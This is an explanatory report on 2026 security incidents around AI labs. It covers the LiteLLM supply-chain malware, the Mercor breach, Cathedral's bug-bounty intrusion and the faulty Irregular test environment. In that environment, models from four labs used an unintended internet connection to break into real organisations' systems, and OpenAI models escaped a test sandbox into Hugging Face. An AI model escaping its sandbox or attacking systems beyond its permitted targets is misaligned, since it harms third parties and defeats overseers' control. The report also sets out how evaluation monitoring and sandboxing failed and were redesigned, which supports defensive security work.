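Other attacks need little model usage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit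 the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Spending limits and usage alerts might not catch an intruder whose usage cost this little, so one compromised account could well be enough for a task of this size.

### Gates that only need to delay

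Anthropic meant Project Glasswing only as a temporary head start for defenders. Toner makes a general case for such head starts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so restrictions on it become harder to enforce and eventually fail. Toner calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer" and says society should use it to strengthen its defences. An article in Lawfare compares restricted access to a quarantine and warns that the head start is worth nothing if defenders waste it.

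The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long this period lasts. In July AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model scored 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

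The restricted Claude Mythos 5 dates from June. In November, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter gap on a general index, putting the same Kimi model 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December.

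A gate for a cybersecurity model therefore may only have to hold for about five months. After that, an attacker can download a comparable model, so a stolen credential for the older one is much less useful. In the original example, with 2,100 independent credentials and a constant risk through the year, the first compromise would come after three months on average, and the chance of at least one within five months would be 81%. But most people who obtain a credential may lack the skill or the desire to do serious damage. If one compromise in ten reached somebody dangerous, the chance of at least one such compromise within five months would be only about 15%. The one-in-ten fraction is a guess, and a lab facing determined foreign intelligence services should assume a higher one.

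Some evidence suggests that the head start helped. Mosk compared firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using any of its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

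The number of exploited flaws did not change, but these shares fell because the firms were disclosing many additional flaws that attackers didn't use. This fits Mosk's interpretation that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the firms, China has different disclosure rules, and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

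The Discord group had access during the first two weeks of Glasswing, so a partner gate can let in unauthorized users and still give defenders an advantage. But a criminal group with the same contractor's login might have done far more harm.

A stricter gate would also have drawbacks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that keeping a model fully closed can limit the defensive benefit to a small group. In Mosk's data, independent researchers without access to Mythos reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and shifted to other companies' software. Admitting more defenders would spread the benefit but create more credentials. If the lab in the example doubled its partner credentials to 4,000 and the rate of compromise stayed the same, the average time to the first compromise would fall from three months to two.

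## How the LiteLLM compromise collected credentials

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that passes requests to AI models. The added code searched machines for credentials and sent them to the attackers. They could publish under LiteLLM's name because its build pipeline had run Trivy, a security scanner that the same group had tampered with on 19 March.

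### One package beside many keys

AI providers use different request formats, so a program written for one company's models needs changes before it works with another's. The LiteLLM package removes most of this work by letting developers write every request in OpenAI's format and translating it for any of the more than 100 models it supports.

Some developers use LiteLLM as a library inside their own program, where it reads API keys from the program's settings. Others run it as a gateway, a shared server that keeps the providers' keys in its database. LiteLLM needs the keys in both cases because it translates the requests and sends them to the providers.

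LiteLLM is also downloaded about 3.4 million times a day, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so LiteLLM has far fewer users than that, but a malicious version can still reach many machines within an hour.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

Trivy, a scanner from the security company Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. A scanner has to read most of what it checks, including configuration files and settings where developers keep secrets. As Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out, an attacker who controls the scanner gets the same access.

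In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the Trivy scanner's automation and took a privileged token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used one that still worked to alter trivy-action, a component that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. They pointed its version tags at different code. A tag is a readable label for a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough permission can move it. Aqua counted 76 redirected tags out of 77, while Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* gives 75 out of 76.

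A project could therefore request a version it had used safely for months and receive code that stole credentials. The real scan still ran afterwards and gave normal results, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything. The altered tags stayed in place for about 12 hours. The attackers also released a malicious version of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed the scanner Trivy without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two other weaknesses in the pipeline, which ran on a service called CircleCI. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there as fixed secrets. Trivy could therefore read a publishing token it didn't need.

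The token was a long-lived bearer credential, so anyone who had it could upload new versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. If LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious scanner during those 12 hours, the attackers held the token for about four days before using it, and revoking it at any point in that time would have prevented the release.

The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, so the public source code on GitHub never contained the malware. Someone could have reviewed that code carefully, found nothing wrong, and still installed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, treats this mismatch between source code and distributed packages as a separate risk.

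### What the two versions did

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway module. The code ran when a program loaded that module. Thirteen minutes later the attackers published 1.82.8, which kept this code and added a file that Python runs every time it starts. After a developer installed 1.82.8, starting any Python program on the machine triggered the attack, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

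Trend Micro found that the malware looked for more than 50 categories of secrets, including server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, API keys for AI models, cryptocurrency wallets and users' command histories. If it found credentials for Amazon's cloud, it used them to request more secrets from Amazon's service for storing them, so an infected laptop could expose credentials that had never been on it.

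The malware encrypted everything it collected so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. A victim who had recorded the outgoing traffic could see that data had left but not what it contained. Datadog Security Labs advised companies to assume that the attackers had every credential from any machine or build job that had installed either version.

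The malware also tried to spread and to remain on infected machines. If it found a credential for Kubernetes, a system many companies use to manage programs across a group of machines, it tried to read every secret in the group and install itself on every machine. It also left a background program, labelled "System Telemetry Service", that regularly contacted the attackers' server for more software to run. When Snyk examined the server, it was returning only YouTube links, which the program ignored. The attackers could have switched to real instructions at any time, so removing LiteLLM did not make an infected machine safe.

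Snyk and Trend Micro attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group active since at least December 2025. The best technical evidence is that the security company Wiz found the same encryption key in the malware used against LiteLLM and two scanners, Trivy and Checkmarx KICS. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on the morning of 24 March the group also used its Telegram channel to announce a large attack and hint at a project with more than 35,000 stars on GitHub.

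The group used what it stole from one project to attack the next. After compromising Trivy, it released a worm on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, that used stolen publishing tokens to infect 28 packages in under a minute. Three days after compromising LiteLLM, the group compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone service. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. AI companies were exposed because they use the same developer tools as everyone else and keep valuable keys alongside them.

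### How a fault exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor when his computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. The file launched a new Python process to do its work, but each new process ran the file again and launched another, until the machine stopped responding.

The attackers had not intended this. Trend Micro judged that the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks without the mistake, and noted that no security tool had caught it.

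McMahon's warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. Just under an hour later, the attackers tried to bury it under 88 comments, posted from 73 stolen accounts in 102 seconds. They then closed the discussion using a LiteLLM maintainer's account. By then people were discussing the warning on other sites, and 13 users had reported the package through PyPI's form.

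### Installing LiteLLM without choosing it

McMahon's computer installed LiteLLM automatically because a plugin he was testing required it. Programmers call such a package an indirect or transitive dependency. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the installer works through their lists too. If one list accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, the installer normally picks the newest, which on the morning of 24 March was malicious.

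Snyk counted ten projects that used LiteLLM and moved to exclude the bad versions that day, including the AI development tools DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI. Aider, a coding assistant, was safe because it had already specified an older version. A company using one of these tools could have had LiteLLM on its machines without any employee approving it. An AI lab has the same problem with its vendors, since it would also need to know which packages their tools install.

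### How long, how many downloads, how many victims

Published figures for the exposure differ widely.

| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | No figure |
| InfoQ | No figure | More than 40,000 |

The figure in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is wrong if the other recorded times are right. McMahon published his warning after 69 minutes, and the first report reached PyPI ten minutes later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the servers and quarantined the package.

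The two download figures may cover different periods. PyPI's count averages about 780 downloads a minute. At that rate, downloads would reach the 40,000 reported in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) in about 50 minutes, so the lower figure looks like a count of roughly the first hour. PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time had no fixed version and took the latest.

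Neither figure shows how many organisations were affected, because one company's build system might download a package hundreds of times a day, and some downloads may never have run. There is no reliable public count of victims. The best-known victim is Mercor, a data supplier. An attacker trying to get into a lab could gain more from compromising one such supplier than from compromising thousands of hobbyists.

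### A stolen token or a hijacked account

The better-supported explanation for the LiteLLM compromise is that an API token was exposed through Trivy. The official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, gives this explanation, and Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, later gave it too. Early reports often attributed the compromise to a hijacked maintainer account. LiteLLM's first notice said someone might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and CircleCI's *Reminder* to its customers repeated this possibility. Trend Micro, relying on FutureSearch, also described hijacked accounts.

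Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication from everyone who publishes packages, so a thief who hijacks an account needs to pass it to sign in. The thief could then add new owners or create more tokens. Someone with only a publishing token can't do those things but can upload packages without signing in, so stronger login rules would not have stopped the March upload.

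The confusion probably arose because the attackers did use a maintainer's account on GitHub, a separate service, to close McMahon's warning. A stolen GitHub token could have let them do this, so it doesn't prove that they knew a password. LiteLLM replaced its keys for both services and moved its maintainers to new accounts.

### The rebuilt pipeline and the October release

LiteLLM paused releases for a week while two security firms, Mandiant and Veria Labs, examined its systems. It published version 1.83.0 on 30 March from a new pipeline. Dholakia says in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the new pipeline ran tests and scans in isolated environments and handled releases in a different, separately controlled code repository. Publishing to PyPI no longer required a long-lived token. LiteLLM also began to sign its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software that many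 companies use instead of the PyPI package.

On 21 October 2026 this new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

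It still worked on 10 October, when an intruder used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control over every repository. GitHub had issued it after a two-factor login, and it did not trigger the extra identity checks GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions.

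The intruder used the owner's token to alter automated jobs so that they exposed the secrets they could access, and to obtain two engineers' tokens. The intruder also got into several other internal systems, looking mainly for tokens for AI providers' APIs.

The intruder proposed changing LiteLLM's release system to fetch its code from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release, and the intruder had two engineers' tokens.

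The security controls were not really independent, although LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had needed to defeat multiple independent ones (the notice is reproduced in LiteLLM's *20 posts tagged with "security"*). Wang acknowledges that the intruder could have removed the approval rule with the owner's token alone, and thinks the intruder used the engineers' tokens mainly to attract less attention.

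The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The infected container images remained available for almost an hour longer because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. The official container images, which had been safe in March, carried the malware this time, including those under labels such as "latest", which many companies use to receive updates automatically.

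### Where each defence would have acted

| Defence | Against the March attack | Against the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM fixes the version of its scanner | Keeps the malicious scanner out | No effect |
| Isolated build steps | Keep the publishing token away from the scanner | In place, but the owner's token could change the build |
| Trusted publishing | Leaves no stored token to steal | In place, and the intruder published through it |
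| Signed provenance | Exposes an upload from outside the pipeline, if users check | Might reveal the wrong source, if users check |
| Users lock versions and hashes | Protects those who did not update that day | Same |
| Users wait three days before updating | Protects those who wait | Same |

Developers call locking a component to one version "pinning". For a component fetched from GitHub, pinning a version number may not be enough, because the attackers moved nearly all of trivy-action's tags. A commit hash, a long string computed from the code and its history, is safer because altered code has a different hash. However, some older versions of trivy-action fetched another component, setup-trivy, without pinning it, according to the advisory published by GCVE, a database of vulnerabilities. A project could therefore pin trivy-action correctly and still run malicious code from setup-trivy.

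Isolation would have let LiteLLM run the malicious scanner without losing its publishing token. The scanner could still have stolen any secrets in its own environment, so isolation limits the damage only if each step receives few credentials. Isolation also can't be relied on if the attacker can rewrite the steps, as the October intruder could.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with an identity check. The project tells PyPI which repository and automated job may publish its package. When that job runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity, which PyPI exchanges for a token that soon expires. Had LiteLLM used trusted publishing in March, the attackers would have found no permanent token to use four days later. But malicious code running inside the publishing job could still request a token and use it immediately, so the job must be isolated for trusted publishing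 to be effective. LiteLLM also had to move its publishing from CircleCI to GitHub because PyPI did not list CircleCI as a supported service.

Provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built. The March uploads would have lacked a valid record from LiteLLM's pipeline, and a company that required one could have refused them. But LiteLLM did not yet publish such records, so a missing one would not have seemed unusual.

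In October the container images came from the genuine pipeline and had valid signatures, but a signature only proves that the holder of the signing key, or the approved build job, produced the file. A detailed provenance record might have shown that the code came from an unfamiliar repository, but only if it listed everything the job had fetched and someone compared it with earlier releases. Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed its releases with a certificate tied to the build instead of a stored key. This removes a secret that attackers could steal, but it would not have stopped an intruder who controlled the build.

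Users can protect themselves with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. An installer using such a file would not have installed 1.82.7 or 1.107.0. But anyone who updated the file while a malicious version was online would have locked in the malware and its hash. Snyk stresses that the March versions passed hash checks because the files matched what PyPI was offering.

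Waiting a few days before installing new versions deals with that case. PyPI gives three days as an example, and it removed both malicious releases in under three hours. Waiting is probably the most effective measure available to users, and it takes little effort. It relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, which happened quickly in March because the attackers had made a mistake. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. It can fail completely for tools like trivy-action, because an old version tag may point to code that an attacker changed an hour ago.

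A company can also avoid installing a package at all. On 11 May 2026 the security firm Aikido discovered an attack that had published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package that the French AI lab Mistral provides for using its models from Python. This put Mistral's customers at risk, which is different from giving the attackers access to its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and had never installed the package.

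## Data suppliers, outside testers and business software

Mercor, the best-known victim of the LiteLLM compromise, produces training data for several competing AI labs. Later in 2026, the labs also had security problems with a company that tests their models and with ordinary office software. A breach at a data supplier can reveal how a lab trains its models, a tester's mistake can let a lab's model attack third parties' computers, and a flaw in office software can expose staff records and internal messages.

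### What a data supplier holds

Labs train their models partly on existing text and partly on material they commission. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to help produce that material, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Labs use some of it for fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and some for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

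An expert can't do this work without knowing what the lab wants. Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at reading hospital notes. A doctor might receive a project guide, write a difficult case, and list what a good answer must contain, with points for each item. Other contractors could then score the model's attempts against that list. The guide and scoring list show which skill the lab is working on and what it counts as a good answer, and the scores show where its current model falls short. A competitor would find it hard to work all this out from the finished model.

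Mercor also has to check experts' qualifications, interview them and pay them, so its systems hold identity documents and recorded interviews as well as the instructions of rival labs. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

### The Mercor breach

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, and said outside investigators were examining the breach. Since the LiteLLM malware collected credentials, somebody most likely used credentials from a Mercor machine to reach the company's data, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had the data, but Nolan found it unclear how the group had got it, and Mercor did not answer questions about the claim. Researchers at Wiz believed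 that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have passed stolen credentials or data to the other.

Lapsus$ claims to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make some theft likely, but they don't establish the total, which Mercor has not confirmed. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown (939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents) to court filings and the hackers' claims. The article also dates the malicious LiteLLM release to 27 March, but it happened on 24 March.

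Even if the total is right, it is a poor measure of what the labs lost. Nearly three quarters of it would be videos and identity documents, and most of the rest would be Mercor's own platform code. A labelling guide is text and takes up almost no space. The material that matters most to a lab could be in the database or in a few Slack conversations.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and did not publicly explain why. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, while Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by 4 April. Losing a customer of Meta's size would be expensive for Mercor, which was earning revenue at a rate of $500 million a year by September 2025.

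A pause doesn't recover anything the supplier has already lost. A lab can disable and replace a stolen API key within minutes. It can also rewrite its labelling rules, but a competitor who has read the old ones still knows how the lab was training its models a few months earlier. The clearest public sign that details about labs got out is the Discord group's claim that it used Mercor data to work out where to find Claude Mythos Preview. A naming format is a minor secret compared with a training method, so the claim is weak evidence about whether competitors obtained anything more valuable.

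Because several labs used Mercor, one breach there put the training secrets of all of them at risk. Credentials can fail together in a similar way.

The contractors may have lost more than the labs. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. On 1 April, Lisa Gill filed a class action in federal court in California, alleging that Mercor had failed to maintain adequate security and had relied on LiteLLM without enough monitoring.

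Later in April Mercor was facing at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an automatically generated summary in its AI incident database. Beyond the breach itself, plaintiffs say Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it monitored contractors and collected and shared their data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers. These complaints also bear on security, because thieves can't steal screenshots that a supplier never collected. It is unclear whether any suit has since reached a ruling or settlement.

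### The faulty test environment at Irregular

Irregular, an outside security company, tested the hacking ability of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models with reduced safeguards because they wanted to measure what a model could do without filters. Irregular used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a simulated company's machines and find a hidden piece of information.

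The simulated networks should have had no internet connection, but they did, and models from all four labs used it to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular was using valid access to the models, not stolen credentials, for the work the labs had hired it to do, so stronger logins would not have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious one, the model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. OpenAI (2026) described one affected website. Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, in a statement reproduced in Deccan Chronicle's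 *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Adding these numbers could count the same victim twice. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a fictional target whose name matched a real web address, and the fictional company in Google's tests had the same name as a real one. If Irregular gave several labs the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company. The public accounts omit the victims' names, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

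In these incidents, the labs lost control over what their models did, and other organisations suffered the damage. No loss of the labs' weights or customer data has been reported. Anthropic quickly reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer questions about possible legal action or contact from law enforcement, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

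### A misconfiguration or a misunderstanding

Irregular told Martin that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and in September it said the same of Google's. But the companies describe the fault differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Anthropic also used the word misconfiguration, but attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner.

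The choice of words affects who should have prevented the incidents. If both sides had agreed on a sealed network and Irregular set it up wrongly, the vendor was at fault. If they had never properly agreed, each could reasonably have thought the other was responsible for checking. An unnamed source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations about how the tests would run. That supports Anthropic's version, but it comes from one person whose interests are unknown.

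Anthropic acknowledged that either it or the vendor could have caught the fault by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, or reading the results more carefully afterwards. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible policy for a lab whatever the contract says, because the vendor has less to lose if the lab's model causes harm.

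Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents show a problem with managing suppliers, because they all came from one faulty test environment. If four labs had independently lost control of four models, the incidents would mainly show what models can do. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes that the incidents would not have occurred on a properly isolated network, but it also found fault with its models' conduct. The shared cause is only mildly reassuring, because it means that four of the largest AI developers had the same point of failure outside their own networks, and that none of them found it for months.

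### How the fault came to light

The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, about six months before anyone recognised the problem. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which its models had broken out of a different test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next.

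| Lab | How the lab and Irregular exchanged the news | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July, with a fourth case on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular says it told the labs in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular says it told the labs in late July | 18 September |

Constantin reports that Irregular told the labs. But Anthropic says it warned Irregular first, and the dates suggest that Irregular then alerted its other customers. If so, Google and Meta learned that their models had broken into real systems because OpenAI had published an account of something else and Anthropic had acted on it. Without that publication, the connection might have stayed open for much longer.

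Google's incidents happened in May, but it did not confirm them until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Sabin credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting them first. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations, so they may have known before the public did. On 7 August Martin had asked Irregular whether the three labs then known were the only ones affected, and the company declined to say. Irregular later said that by that date it had already told every relevant lab, presumably including Google. A vendor may have good reasons to let its clients make their own announcements, but outsiders underestimated the problem for six weeks as a result.

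The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in the same month and noticed it much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July. Three days later, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says the institute informed it on 3 August, six days after the detection. A tester that monitors its network can evidently stop such an incident within days, but the lab may not learn of it for most of a week.

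### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a batch of online runs that the review had missed. The batch included the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the partner in that case too.

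The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had done. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

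The search had to be large because Anthropic did not know which of its tests had been connected to the internet. A reliable record of each vendor environment's settings would have made it far smaller. The result also does not rule out milder incidents. METR has begun with an eight-week agreement, which it and Anthropic can extend, and may speak to employees and hear confidential information from them.

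Anthropic could search only because it had the transcripts. OpenAI's August statement relied on Irregular's investigation to describe what OpenAI's model had done and whom it had affected. A lab in that position has to trust the company whose mistake caused the incident, at least until it has checked the records itself.

### The changes of 31 August

Since April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Irregular's environment lacked this default block. Anthropic wrote on 31 August: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

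After the July discoveries, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It has since resumed them under new practices, and it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By September it was describing the practices as requirements that partners must meet before testing.

Tests must now run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's own API, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. API keys stay outside the sandbox, since a model whose task is to break into machines might otherwise find a working key on one of them.

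Before the test, the tester should have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision. The tester should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the exercise. Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. During the test, an automated monitor should end any run that goes beyond them and alert a person. Tests that need internet access require separate arrangements with Anthropic.

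Checking the network first would probably have revealed the open connection, and a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene, because each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the testers do most of the checking themselves, and the August announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic will verify that they do it.

The practices also leave a gap in partner gating because they don't cover partners with access to Claude Mythos 5. Those partners also use the model without cyber safeguards, and on 31 August Anthropic was still developing similar practices for them.

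OpenAI promised to review its outside testing, covering network isolation, credential handling, conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers must report incidents. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems and was writing a paper on running such tests safely.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

A lab can protect its models carefully and still use the same sales and personnel software as other companies. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered some of the lab's internal systems through such software. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The startup was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws.

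Cathedral says its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. The agents exploited flaws in a product that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral told the product's maker about the flaws but did not name it publicly, for security reasons.

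Anthropic confirmed the access and said it was limited to parts of its sales, HR and IT systems. These contained business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic user account records. The researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. The company closed the route, informed federal officials, and disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

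The descriptions are compatible but give different impressions. Anthropic lists the departments whose systems Cathedral entered, and Cathedral lists what it could read there. Even an IT system that sounds unimportant can contain messages about almost anything a company does.

Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into the lab's own software, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic presumably meant this as a defence, and it does suggest that its own software resisted a serious attempt. But this did little to protect the lab, because the same attackers then tried an outside supplier's product and were reading internal messages in less than a day.

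In a draft report, Cathedral described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and called its findings a warning to American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, and accused the startup of breaking some of the bounty programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

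Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools and recently won contracts with three federal agencies, gains from alarming results. Anthropic has reason to play them down, particularly since it clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the programme's rules without a full record of what the agents did.

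Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, nearly everyone struggles with the risk from outside applications connected to a company's systems, but the findings showed that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

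Stamos's assessment fits the known facts best. Neither company has described anything that amounts to the theft of a model, so the broadest claims about national security go beyond the evidence. But a foreign intelligence service would find salaries, job offers and discussions of unreleased models useful for choosing whom to recruit or deceive. Neither company has said whether the messages that Cathedral could read contained credentials, which could have extended access well beyond the first system.

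Detection worked better than it had in the Mythos case in April, when outsiders used a restricted model for two weeks. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. A same-day response is good by ordinary standards, but software agents can copy a lot of text in a few hours, so much of the data may already have been taken. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws against it. Other customers of the same software can't easily check their own records until they know which product it was.

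### The Mixpanel incident

OpenAI had a smaller problem with business software in November 2025. It used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study activity on the website where developers manage their API accounts. An attacker entered part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. Mixpanel discovered this on 9 November, told OpenAI it was investigating, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

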